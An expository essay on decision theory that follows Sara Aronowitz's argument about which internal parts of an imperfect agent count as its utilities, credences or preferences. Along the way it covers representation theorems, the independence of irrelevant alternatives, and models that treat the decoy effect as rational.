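# How rational-choice models can describe imperfect agents whose internal parts matter

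## Ideal theory, real agents and the attempt to join them

Decision theory is the mathematical study of how to choose well when the results of a choice are uncertain. It describes an ideal agent who meets all the theory's requirements and has no limits of time, memory or calculation. No real person is like that, but psychologists, economists and philosophers still use the theory's terms, such as "utility", "credence" and "preference", to describe real people. A real person has memories, habits and moods, and processes that retrieve and combine them. When she chooses imperfectly, it is unclear which of these parts, if any, is her "utility" or her "preference".

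### The ideal agent

A credence is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly an agent believes something. A utility is a number that measures how much she values an outcome, and a preference is her ranking of one option above another. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that it will come about. For outcomes x₁ to xₙ with credences p₁ to pₙ, this is Σ pᵢ·u(xᵢ). The ideal agent picks the option with the highest expected utility.

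The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a bet that loses €10 or wins €20. If each euro is worth one unit of utility, an agent whose credence in winning is ½ has an expected utility of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5 from betting and 0 from refusing, so she takes the bet. If her credence falls to ⅓, the expected utility of betting is ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 = 0, and she is indifferent. For any credence p in winning, the expected utility of betting is 30p − 10, so she should bet exactly when p is above ⅓.

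The theory doesn't require the agent to do this arithmetic in her head. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the utilities from preferences over gambles with known probabilities. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles, and her rankings must be transitive: if she ranks P at least as high as Q, and Q at least as high as R, she ranks P at least as high as R. For any such trio, some mixture of P and R must be exactly as good to her as Q. Finally, if she ranks P at least as high as Q, she must keep that ranking when both are mixed with the same chance of any third gamble. If her preferences meet these conditions, utilities can be assigned so that her ranking of gambles will always match their expected utilities. The utilities summarise her preferences, whatever goes on inside her, so agents with quite different internal parts can count as the same ideal agent.

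### A menu that reverses a preference

The philosopher Sara Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, illustrates imperfect choice with a restaurant menu. A diner is almost indifferent between Xi'an noodles and eggplant, but on reflection the eggplant sounds a little tastier. Before ordering, she notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles. She isn't going to order them, because she has always preferred the more interesting spices in Xi'an noodles. Yet with all three dishes in view, she starts to lean towards the Xi'an noodles.

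On its face this is irrational, because it breaks the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. Let A > B stand for a strict preference for A over B. In Aronowitz's formulation, if A > B when the choice set is {A, B}, then B > A cannot hold in any larger set that contains both. Here A is the eggplant, B is the Xi'an noodles, and the larger set adds a dish that the diner will not choose. (The name comes from Kenneth Arrow's work of 1951, but the principle at issue is closer to two conditions that Amartya Sen stated in 1970. Aronowitz's version is deliberately weak, so that anyone who breaks it breaks the stronger versions too. It is also a different requirement from von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition about mixing gambles, which textbooks call "independence".)

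IIA is easy to justify if each dish has a fixed value. Suppose a diner values eggplant at 10, Xi'an noodles at 9 and Lanzhou noodles at 6, and always picks the dish she values most. Adding Lanzhou noodles to the menu doesn't change the other two values, so she should still choose eggplant over Xi'an noodles. If she switches to Xi'an noodles, either her values shift with the menu or she is not picking the dish she values most.

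IIA restricts preferences, but a waiter or an experimenter observes only choices. If the diner sometimes orders a dish she doesn't prefer, her orders can reverse while her preferences stay the same. Aronowitz therefore treats a reversed choice as evidence, but not proof, that someone has violated IIA.

Another defence of the diner is that she changed her mind, since preferring eggplant at seven o'clock and noodles at five past is no contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises a similar doubt about experiments on transitivity, many of which mix preferences held at one time with preferences held at different times. But a change of mind could go in any direction, whereas added options of this kind tend to push people towards the better option that they resemble. Aronowitz also allows that a creative enough description of the problem might save the diner. For instance,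 if "Xi'an noodles when Lanzhou noodles are available" is a different option from plain "Xi'an noodles", no preference has reversed. But if every change of menu creates new options, IIA no longer forbids anything.

### Guiding, judging and explaining

How much the reversal matters depends on what we want decision theory for. In *Decision Theory and Rationality*, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez distinguishes three roles. The theory can guide action by prescribing a solution to a decision problem, provide a standard for judging decisions, including how the person framed the problem, and predict or explain what people do. For the diner, guidance might be the advice to ignore the Lanzhou noodles. Judging her decision would mean determining whether she went wrong, and explaining it would mean showing why the extra dish affected her choice.

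Arithmetic has a similar division, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out. Peano's axioms, the standard formal basis for the natural numbers, determine which sums are correct. A school curriculum assumes that standard and takes account of what children can learn. A psychologist of arithmetic describes how people actually add, including their mistakes. The axioms are unsuitable for teaching seven-year-olds, and they don't describe how a child thinks.

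Bermúdez argues that decision theory cannot fill all three roles at once, partly because of the difficulty of saying what "preference" means. According to the review of his book *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that if we infer preferences from choices alone, the resulting theory places no restriction on choices in new situations and cannot explain what causes a choice, though it may have some limited predictive use. One repair is to accept a choice as revealing a preference only when it agrees with what the person says she prefers, but Bermúdez thinks this leads to a regress. The point about causes is the serious one for a psychologist, because "she prefers the noodles" cannot explain why she ordered them if it only restates that she did.

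Many philosophers would reject such a thin notion of preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the theory is as much about beliefs and desires, and how they cohere, as about choice. That makes it more attractive to psychologists, but its coherence conditions still don't specify where in a person to look for the beliefs and desires.

### From bounded rationality to approximate rationality

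Decision theorists knew early on that meeting their theory's ideal could require odd behavior. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory, considered a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she must work out the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize is worth. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe that trying to include it would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

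Consistency of belief is just as demanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's example of someone with only 140 logically independent beliefs. A full check for consistency would cover 2¹⁴⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁴², cases, one for each way of marking the beliefs true or false. (The encyclopedia calls these cases pairs of beliefs, which must be a slip, since 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs.) No human could check that many cases, so a person who holds inconsistent beliefs may have reasoned as well as anyone could.

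Herbert Simon made such limits the starting point of a research programme. In 1955 he proposed to replace the all-knowing "economic man" with an agent whose behaviour fits the information and computing power that organisms actually have in the environments where they live. He later called this bounded rationality. The agent in his 1955 model settles for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. In *Introduction*, a survey of the field's methods, Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Moscati (2014) treat Simon's 1955 article as the seminal one for everything that followed.

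Simon's successors disagree about which piece of the ideal theory to give up. Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others in behavioural economics kept the idea that people maximise something, but changed the utility function so that an option's value can depend on a reference point, such as what the person already owns. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues replaced maximisation with simple rules. An agent using one of these, Take-the-Best, compares two options on the most useful cue and picks the better one, going on to the next cue only if the first doesn't separate them. Such an agent needs no utility function, so the question of where her utilities are may not arise.

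In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson proposed a different approach, which he called rational analysis. Aronowitz tentatively reads the method as starting from the observation that people are surprisingly successful in many domains. The researcher then asks how this could be, given the principles of rationality and the constraints on human psychology, and so looks for ways in which behaviour that at first seems foolish is sensible.

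Aronowitz groups these programmes and others under "approximate rationality", her term for any attempt to join descriptive psychology and normative theory into one account of how a limited agent is and is not rational. She avoids the older names to include researchers who mainly explain how people fall short of rationality.

Psychology can also inform the theory of rationality. Her example is the psychologist Dedre Gentner's research on how people arrive at new ideas by analogy, both in the laboratory and in historical cases such as Johannes Kepler's comparison of light with the "motive power". People carry a structure over from a familiar domain to a new one, then adjust the comparison as they learn more about both. An ideal agent can already survey every possible hypothesis, so the question of whether analogy is a rational way to find new ones only comes up for agents with limits.

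### Why combine the two at all?

Aronowitz gives three reasons, some stronger than others, against leaving the norms to philosophers and the facts to psychologists.

The most persuasive argument concerns ranking. Even if philosophers could work out the ideal from the armchair, nobody meets it, so we mostly want to know who comes closer, and the ideal alone may not settle that. Take-the-Best, for example, can serve an agent well in one environment and badly in another. To rank it against a rival rule, we have to decide which environments count, and Aronowitz suggests that success in the actual world and in worlds much like it might count for more than success in remote ones. Some rankings on a single dimension seem not to depend on the environment. A reflective adult who checks many of her beliefs for consistency seems closer to the ideal than a child who checks few. But such rankings don't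 tell us how to compare two agents when each does better on a different requirement.

Aronowitz's next reason is that the ideal theory may itself depend on facts about people. The modest version of this claim is that watching people succeed can alert theorists to good strategies they had overlooked. Few would deny this, but it concerns how theorists find norms and leaves open what makes those norms correct. The ambitious version, which Aronowitz connects with Hilary Kornblith's work of 2002, is that empirical facts help define what an ideal thinker is, and this is disputed. Defenders of idealisation compare the ideal agent to a frictionless surface in physics. But physicists go on to add friction and regard the resulting model as better, whereas many philosophers treat their results about ideal agents as final.

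The remaining reason is that psychology may depend on norms, rather than the reverse. To describe a child as adding badly, we must already take her to be trying to add. If she answers "23" to "2 and 3", she may have added wrongly or joined two digits correctly. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett held that something like this is true of the mind in general. On their view, we attribute beliefs and intentions to a creature only once we interpret its behaviour as aimed at goals, and other things being equal we prefer interpretations on which the behaviour makes sense. Aronowitz adds that we could perhaps study people the way we study volcanoes, but the result might not be psychology. This is the most contested of the three reasons. It also bears most directly on the diner, because if making sense of people partly fixes their preferences, it might help determine which part of her is the preference.

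### Aronowitz's thesis

Aronowitz is an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, where she studies learning and memory in humans, machines and idealized thinkers. Her paper came out on 20 July 2023 in the third volume of *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of Mind* (Oxford University Press, pages 3 to 28), and she lists Uriah Kriegel as the volume's editor. She has made her penultimate draft public, though its wording may differ in places from the printed chapter.

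The economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, whose work Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues summarise, had already warned that two different models of a limited chooser may fit the same choices equally well. They added that even when only one model fits, its basic terms may have more than one interpretation. Aronowitz takes up this worry about interpretation and connects it to judgements about rationality.

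She argues that almost every theory of approximate rationality has an alternative that no experiment can distinguish from it, but that identifies a different part of the agent as the agent's utilities, credences or preferences. The two theories disagree about how the agent is rational. They might disagree, for example, about whether the diner has stable preferences that she can only partly access or preferences that actually change with the menu. Neither ideal decision theory nor empirical data can settle the matter without a further criterion for what counts as a utility, credence or preference.

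## Why an ideal agent's internal parts can be exchanged

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from preferences over gambles with known probabilities, but in most decisions the probabilities aren't known. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has only her own credence that it will rain. Frank Ramsey, in an essay written in 1926, and Leonard Savage, in a 1954 book, showed how to derive credences and utilities together from preferences. Philosophers call such results representation theorems. These theorems don't prove that an agent's preferences determine what she believes and wants, though many have drawn that conclusion from them.

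### What a representation theorem proves

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, state a typical theorem. Suppose an agent's preferences meet a list of conditions, which usually includes transitivity and some more technical requirements. Then there is exactly one probability function p and one utility function u for which ranking her options by expected utility reproduces her preferences. (For utilities, "exactly one" is a little too strong. We can stretch or shift the whole scale without changing any ranking, as we do when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit.)

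Ramsey derives an agent's credences and utilities from her preferences. He first needs a proposition that she doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin in another city landed heads. Suppose she wants a certain prize and doesn't mind whether she gets it on heads or on tails. Her credence in heads must then be ½. Ramsey can now use bets on that coin to put outcomes on a scale. If the prize has utility 10 and getting nothing has utility 0, an outcome that she likes as much as a bet that pays the prize on heads and nothing on tails has utility 5. Further bets of the same kind determine the utilities of other outcomes. He can then use the scale to measure her other credences. If she is indifferent between getting the prize only if it rains and getting an outcome of utility 6 for certain, then 10p = 6, where p is her credence in rain, so p is 0.6.

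Savage started from an agent's preferences between bets. If she would rather have a prize depend on rain than on snow, he counted her as believing that rain is more likely. With enough of these comparisons, he could put numbers on her credences.

Both methods assume that her credences and utilities combine by the expected-utility rule. In *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Richard Bradley thinks that readers have misunderstood Ramsey partly because decision theorists rarely separate the problem of justifying the theory's claims about rational belief and desire from the problem of measuring how strong an agent's beliefs and desires are. A method of measurement can work well for agents who follow the rule without giving us any reason to think that a particular agent follows it.

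Meacham and Weisberg argue that although the theorem shows we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, we can also represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. In their other example, Sherlock Holmes is an expected-utility maximiser until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now believes that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he values endangering her, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Since his preferences haven't changed, the theorem yields the same p and u as before the blow, and these no longer describe his state of mind.

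The theorem doesn't rule out Holmes's condition. Ruling it out requires an extra assumption about minds, which may be true, that what a person believes and wants has to show up in what she prefers. Easwaran (2014) likewise observes in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* that representation theorems give no indication that the probability function constructed from an agent's preferences must match her degrees of belief.

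The theorem applies only to an agent with a single ranking of her options. If the diner's preference between eggplant and Xi'an noodles really does change with the menu, she has no such ranking, so the theorem doesn't apply to her.

### Changing the credences and the rule together

Even for an agent who meets every condition, the probability function is unique only among probability functions, and only if we hold the expected-utility rule fixed. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. He replaces every credence p with b = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain. A credence of 0.6 in rain becomes 6.4, and a credence of 0.4 in dry weather becomes 4.6. These add up to 11, although certainty is only 10, so b isn't a probability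 function even if we divide it by 10 to make certainty equal 1.

Suppose the agent can take a bet that yields 20 units of utility if it rains and −10 if it stays dry, or accept 7.5 units for certain. The bet's expected utility is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × (−10) = 8, so she bets. If we replace p with b but keep the same rule, the bet scores 6.4 × 20 + 4.6 × (−10) = 82 and the sure payment scores (6.4 + 4.6) × 7.5 = 82.5, so she would switch to the sure payment. The rule has to change as well, and subtracting 1 from each b before multiplying restores the original ranking.

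| Rule | Bet | Sure payment | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ p·u | 8 | 7.5 | Bet |
| Σ b·u | 82 | 82.5 | Sure payment |
| Σ (b − 1)·u | 72 | 67.5 | Bet |

This works for every option she could face. Since b − 1 = 9p, the adjusted total is nine times the expected utility, and multiplying every total by nine can't change their order.

Meacham and Weisberg replace each credence p with f = 1/(1 − p) − 2, where f is infinite when p is 1. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 become 0 and 0.5, while credences of 0.8 and 0.9 become 3 and 8. The order stays the same, but equal steps in belief become very unequal. This makes it harder to describe p and f as the same belief in different notation, as one might describe 0.6 and 6.4. An agent who stored f could still choose exactly as before, as long as her decision rule first converted it back to p by calculating 1 − 1/(f + 2).

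On Meacham and Weisberg's reading, Zynda holds that two representations that fit the same preferences describe the same psychological state, so only what all such representations share is real. On this view, the agent really thinks rain more likely than snow, but there is no fact about how much more likely she thinks it is. Meacham and Weisberg reply that we need facts of that kind. Few people would have to think before staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien. Choosing between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one would take longer, presumably in part because the two credences are closer together. This is a good objection about people, but an ideal agent takes no time to decide anything, so we can't appeal to how long she hesitates.

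Edward Elliott's draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* proposes an account of when two representations are different ways of saying the same thing. He argues that without one, it isn't clear what someone who believes credences are real is claiming when she represents them as probabilities.

### Trading credences against utilities

Two agents can also have ordinary probabilities, follow the ordinary rule and make all the same choices, yet still disagree about what is likely. This is possible when an outcome's utility can depend on the state of the world in which it occurs.

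Suppose Ana and Beth might each lose their job next month. Ana's credence that she will lose hers is 0.5, and €100 is worth 10 units to her either way. Beth's credence is only 0.2, but she would need money badly if she were out of work, so €100 is worth 25 units to her if she loses her job and 6.25 if she keeps it. Weighted by credence, the value of €100 is 5 for both women in each case. For Ana it is 0.5 × 10 either way, and for Beth it is 0.2 × 25 if she loses her job and 0.8 × 6.25 if she keeps it.

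Suppose the same proportions hold for any sum of money, so that it is worth 2.5 times as much to Beth as to Ana if they lose their jobs and 0.625 times as much if they keep them. Then every bet and every insurance policy has the same expected utility for both women. Ana buys insurance because she thinks she is quite likely to lose her job, and Beth because losing hers would hurt, but an insurer who sees only which policies they buy can't tell them apart.

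Savage's theorem gives a unique answer here because it assumes that an outcome's utility is the same in every state. It wrongly assigns Beth Ana's credence of 0.5. Meacham and Weisberg note that the standard theorems misrepresent any agent whose utilities depend on the state, and that people are arguably such agents. Treating "€100 while unemployed" and "€100 while employed" as different outcomes, each with a fixed utility, creates another problem, because Savage's method requires the agent to rank options that pair any outcome with any state. One such option is getting €100 while unemployed in the event that one keeps one's job, and there is no sensible way to rank it.

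### Aronowitz's argument that ideal agents have no inner workings

These examples show that preferences leave the inside of an agent open. Aronowitz makes a stronger claim about the ideal agent, which is that in her case there is nothing inside to get right or wrong. Questions about inner workings include how many parts an agent has, whether she represents possibilities with numbers or with symbols, and whether she has one representation of her utilities or several. For the ideal agent of decision theory, Aronowitz holds, these questions have no answers. Her argument has two premises:

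1. The reasons for counting an agent as ideal, or for giving the ideal agent some property, do not depend on inner workings.
2. An ideal agent is an idealization and not an actual creature, so she has only the features that her role in the theory gives her.

If both are true, nothing gives the ideal agent any particular inner workings, so the question of how she stores her utilities has no answer. "Utility" and "credence" still apply to her, but only as ways of describing a function from the situations she might face to what she might do. If two arrangements of parts give the same function, the theory gives no basis for treating one rather than the other as hers.

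Aronowitz finds support for this in the origins of decision theory. Savage introduced his agent to find criteria for choosing among courses of action. Ramsey set aside belief as something we notice by introspection, and said that probability measures belief as a basis of action. Ramsey's support is less clear, though, because he also called a degree of belief "a causal property" (quoted in Icard's *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, 2016), and a cause of action sounds like something inside the agent.

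Aronowitz's answer draws on the philosopher Peter Railton's distinction between what causes someone to act and the reasons for which she acts. The two often differ in people, who gamble because they are stressed or open the fridge out of habit. An ideal agent acts only when she has a reason and only from that reason, so once we have given the reason there is no further psychological cause to look for. This explains why decision theorists can ignore the distinction, but it is less clear that it shows there is nothing inside the agent, since "she took the umbrella because she was confident of rain" gives a reason and also mentions a state of mind.

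Because the theory leaves out an agent's inner workings, it applies widely. Aronowitz points out that we can use it to evaluate a biology laboratory choosing its next experiments or a traffic control system, neither of which has a mind like ours. The standard definitions of subjective probability rely on an agent's preferences, the odds she thinks fair, or an interpreter's attempt to make sense of her. Icard observes that these definitions, too, apply whatever is going on in her mind. He counts this as a drawback for psychologists who suspect that the brain really represents probabilities, because they want to know how it does so. The visual system has no preferences over a rich set of gambles, and a monkey's brain doesn't assess whether bets are fair.

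### Sure losses and an urn of unknown coins

Everything depends on the premise about reasons, so Aronowitz tests it on arguments that philosophers actually give for the requirements of decision theory.

One family of these is the Dutch book arguments, on which an agent is irrational if she would accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it won't. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth €1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth €1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost her €1.20 and exactly one pays out, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. The argument counts equally against every internal process that would lead her to buy both tickets.

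Whether an agent is exposed to a Dutch book depends on the prices she accepts, however she arrives at them. The agent who uses Zynda's scale stores 6.4 for rain and 4.6 for dry weather, which breaks the laws of probability. But she subtracts 1 and divides by 9 before she bets, so she will pay at most 60 cents for the rain ticket and 40 cents for the dry-weather ticket. At those prices the two tickets cost her €1 and return €1, so nobody can make a sure profit from her.

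Aronowitz then looks for a harder case, in which the fault lies in the credences themselves. The philosopher James Joyce described one in 2005. An urn dispenses coins that could have any bias, and the agent knows nothing about how common each bias is. Perhaps she should have a credence of ½ that a coin from this urn will land heads, as she would for an ordinary coin. But her evidence about the two coins is very different, and Joyce thinks a good theory of credence should treat the two situations differently.

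A precise probability function can do some of this. If the agent spreads her credence evenly over all the possible biases and then sees ten heads in a row, her credence that the next toss will be heads rises to 11/12, whereas for a coin she knows to be fair it stays at ½. Joyce objects that the even spread is too definite. It gives her, for example, a credence of exactly 0.1 that the coin's chance of heads lies between 0.6 and 0.7, and nothing she knows about the urn supports that figure. He prefers to model her with a set of probability functions.

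Aronowitz replies that Joyce is objecting to how much information the credences contain, although this looks like a demand about what is in the agent's head. For an ideal agent, Aronowitz offers a simple test of that information: her credences distinguish two situations exactly when they would let her, at least in principle, act differently in them. An agent with a set of probability functions might refuse both sides of a bet when an agent with precise credences would take one, so the two would act differently. The reply is convincing as long as some such difference exists. If Joyce would still object to overly precise credences in an agent who made all the same choices as one with imprecise credences, Aronowitz's premise would be in doubt.

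A different argument of Joyce's, from 1998, challenges the premise more strongly, although Aronowitz doesn't discuss it. As Easwaran describes it, Joyce argued that credences should obey the laws of probability because of their accuracy, or closeness to the truth, without connecting those credences to action. By that standard, if Ana and Beth both keep their jobs, Beth's credence of 0.2 in losing hers was more accurate than Ana's 0.5. If we score error by squaring the distance from the truth, Beth's error is 0.04 and Ana's is 0.25. Yet they made all the same choices, so at least one kind of reason for calling a state of mind better doesn't depend on choice.

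Aronowitz could answer that behaviour includes what people say, and that Ana and Beth would give different answers if asked how likely they were to lose their jobs. She also claims only that the arguments in the field are "almost always" indifferent to inner workings. And Beth's credence is equally accurate whether she stores it as 0.2 or, on Zynda's scale, as 2.8. Aronowitz's premise looks safe for questions about how an agent stores her credences, but less safe for the question of which credences she has, at least if her choices between options are our only evidence.

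### The case for real mental states

Many philosophers think that credences and utilities are real states of mind, and that preferences are at best evidence of them. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call this mentalism. On their definition, mentalists hold that the preferences and beliefs in a social-scientific theory are real phenomena, on a par with electrons and electromagnetic fields, while behaviourists hold that talk of preferences and beliefs only redescribes what people do. Behaviourism has gone out of fashion in psychology but remains influential in economics, and Dietrich and List argue that mentalism fits better with good scientific practice. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007) go further and hold that the concept of credence doesn't depend on any link with action, so someone who wanted nothing could still think rain more likely than not.

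Meacham and Weisberg treat credence and utility as theoretical notions that grew out of the everyday notions of confidence and desire. They think psychological research is needed to find out what credence and utility are, and even whether they are viable notions. They see two problems with defining them through a representation theorem. Most people would have no credences or utilities, because their preferences break the theorem's conditions. The rest would maximise expected utility by definition, so it would be pointless to tell them that they ought to.

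Stretching the notion of utility to fit whatever people do is no better. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. We could say they get special pleasure from a large percentage discount. If we always allow such explanations, Meacham and Weisberg warn, utility becomes "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out".

Mentalists about the ideal agent deny the premise about reasons. Meacham and Weisberg imagine a man called Jones who prefers to pour the fine whisky in front of him down the sink, although drinking it has the highest expected utility for him. His preferences meet every condition of the theorem, because they match those of some possible, more puritanical agent. If an ideal agent only needs preferences that fit together, Jones has done nothing wrong. But if an ideal agent must maximise expected utility by her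 own credences and utilities, he falls short, and we can't say so without mentioning what he actually believes and wants. A mentalist can accept that an ideal agent has only the features her role gives her, but insist that this role includes having beliefs and desires that produce her choices.

The mentalist seems to be right about Jones, since most of us would say that he is acting against his own interests. But that would establish only that the ideal agent has beliefs and desires, not how she stores them or which of several connected processes they consist in. Dietrich and List themselves reject what they call the radical neuroeconomic view, on which we should explain behaviour by brain processes. Christopher Clarke, in *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics*, doubts that there is any sharp line between mentalism and its rival. He considers the functionalist version of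 mentalism, on which something is a belief because of the role it plays, and argues that its hypotheses amount to hypotheses about which outputs the agent is disposed to give for which inputs. If he is right, many mentalists are much closer to Aronowitz than they appear.

### When steps take time

Aronowitz doesn't conclude that inner workings never matter, and she uses a comparison from the theory of computation to show the limit of her argument. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following fixed rules one step at a time. An abacus machine is a different idealised computer that can compute exactly the same functions, so there is no real difference between the two if we care only about which functions a machine can compute.

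Turing machines themselves come in two varieties. A deterministic machine has at most one permitted next step at any point. A non-deterministic machine may have several, and it counts as finding a solution if any of the paths open to it leads to one. Here too the set of computable functions is the same, because a deterministic machine can simulate a non-deterministic one by trying the paths one after another. But the simulation can take vastly more steps. With two options at each of 20 steps there are 2²⁰ paths, or just over a million. (Whether a cleverer method could always avoid this explosion is the problem known as P versus NP. Aronowitz's comparison doesn't depend on the answer, since trying every path is already a different way of working.)

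The difference between a deterministic and a non-deterministic machine has no consequences when steps take no time, but the non-deterministic machine is faster once each step takes some fixed amount of time, however small. Aronowitz concludes that even the slightest move away from the ideal starts to make differences in inner workings "consequential, and hence real".

In the ideal theory, the agent who uses Zynda's scale is likewise the same as the agent with ordinary credences. But if arithmetic takes time, she is slower, because she has to subtract 1 from every number before she can use it. A psychologist might detect the extra step by timing her, but that wouldn't tell him whether her credence in rain is the 6.4 she stores or the 5.4 she gets by subtracting.

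## The decoy effect and a model that calls it rational

The diner who leans towards Xi'an noodles once Lanzhou noodles are on the menu shows the decoy effect, also called the attraction effect. People choose an option more often when a similar but worse option is also available. The worse option is the decoy, the one it resembles is the target, and the third is the competitor. Only the target dominates the decoy, meaning it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

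Huber, Payne and Puto reported the effect in 1982. In their experiment, described in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016), 93 people chose between pairs of cars, restaurants, beers and other products. In each pair, one product was better on a feature such as price, and the other was better on a feature such as quality. Two weeks later the same people chose again with a decoy as a third option, and the target's share rose by nine percentage points. Biologists have since reported similar effects in birds, bees and slime moulds.

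Howes and colleagues argue that such reversals are rational for an agent who can't calculate exactly what her options are worth. Their model specifies how the agent works internally, so we can follow what happens when she reverses a choice.

### Wedell's gambles

In 1991 the psychologist Douglas Wedell tested the effect with gambles. One of his problems offered an 83% chance of $12, a 67% chance of $15 and a 78% chance of $10. The last gamble, the decoy, is worse than the first on both probability and prize, but more likely to pay than the second. In the matching problem, Wedell kept the first two gambles and changed the decoy to a 62% chance of $13, which is worse than the second gamble on both probability and prize but has a larger prize than the first. The two main gambles have almost the same expected value, 0.83 × $12 = $9.96 and 0.67 × $15 = $10.05. The decoys' expected values are only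 $7.80 and $8.06.

Wedell counted a reversal when someone chose the target both times, which means the first gamble in the first problem and the second gamble in the second. About 20% of choices showed this pattern. Since people sometimes switch for no particular reason, he also counted inverse reversals, in which someone chose the competitor both times. Reversals were more common than inverse reversals when the decoy was close to only one gamble, but not in a control condition where the decoy was inferior to both. So adding just any bad gamble doesn't produce the effect.

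Wedell always offered three gambles, so he didn't observe anyone choosing between the main two alone. Still, if a participant who reversed her choice strictly preferred one of those two, one of her choices went against that preference and violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives. But she may have been indifferent, since the gambles were worth nearly the same, and Aronowitz's version of the principle covers only strict preferences.

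### An agent with two imperfect sources of information

Most people find it hard to multiply 0.67 by 15 in their heads, but they can easily see that $15 is more than $12. The agent in Howes and colleagues' model uses both calculations and comparisons like these. She faces three gambles, and gamble i offers a prize vᵢ with probability pᵢ.

1. She treats the gambles as random draws from an environment E. In this environment, probabilities follow a beta distribution, p ~ B(a, b), and prizes follow a normal distribution, v ~ N(μ, s²). Probabilities and prizes may have a correlation r.
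2. She calculates the value of each gamble with some noise: Mᵢ = pᵢ^α × U(vᵢ) + ε, where ε ~ N(0, σ²). U is her utility for money, α lets her distort probabilities, and σ is the calculation noise. If α = 1 and U(v) = v, then Mᵢ is the gamble's expected value plus a random error.
3. She compares the gambles in pairs, noting which has the higher probability and which the larger prize. For probabilities, she records "lower" if pᵢ < pⱼ − τ, "equal" if |pᵢ − pⱼ| ≤ τ and "higher" if pᵢ > pⱼ + τ. The tolerance τ is 0.011 for probabilities and 1.1 for prizes, so $12 and $13 count as equal. With a small probability of error, she instead records one of the three answers at random. Her six comparisons make up the ordinal observation R.
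4. She estimates each gamble's expected value from everything she has observed, EV(i) = E[pᵢ × vᵢ | M, R, E], and chooses the gamble with the highest estimate.

For the last step, she has to know the average value of gambles that look like these. To calculate this, Howes and colleagues simulated between one and fifty billion random trios of gambles, grouped them by what the agent would observe, and averaged the true values in each group. They distinguished more than 1.2 billion possible combinations of observations. Nobody does this calculation in her head, and they don't claim otherwise. They argue that many simpler ways of combining the two sources would also do better than using either source alone.

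In one simulation, the average value of the agent's choices fell as calculation noise grew, but it fell more slowly if she also used the ordinal comparisons. An agent with noisy arithmetic would earn less on average if she ignored them. On this account, the decoy provides new information about what the gambles are worth, so someone can reverse her choice without changing what she wants from a gamble.

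### What the ranks reveal

A made-up example shows how a decoy can be informative. Suppose probabilities and prizes are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent knows only how the gambles rank on each. With two gambles, the higher draw averages 2/3 and the lower averages 1/3. With three gambles, the averages are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. As in Wedell's problems, the first gamble has the higher probability and the second has the larger prize.

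| Third gamble | Value of first | Value of second | Value of third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.222 | 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.222 | |
| Decoy that only the second dominates | 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.1875 | 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.375 | 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125 |
| Decoy that only the first dominates | 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.375 | 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.1875 | 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.125 |
| Decoy that both dominate | 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.375 | 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.375 | 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.0625 |

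Without a decoy, the agent has no reason to favour either gamble. If only the second gamble dominates a decoy, she should expect it to be worth twice as much as the first. A decoy that both gambles dominate, like the one in Wedell's control condition, leaves them tied.

Here the decoy only breaks a tie, but a decoy can also reverse an existing advantage. For one set of distributions, Howes and colleagues found that when there were only two gambles, the one with the larger prize was slightly better on average. Adding a decoy dominated by the higher-probability gamble made that gamble the better choice.

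They also give a more general argument. Suppose three options, A, B and D, have unknown values from the same distribution, and the agent learns only that B is worth more than D. Of the six equally likely orderings, three put B above D, and two of those also put B above A. Learning that B is better than D therefore raises the probability that B is better than A from 1/2 to 2/3.

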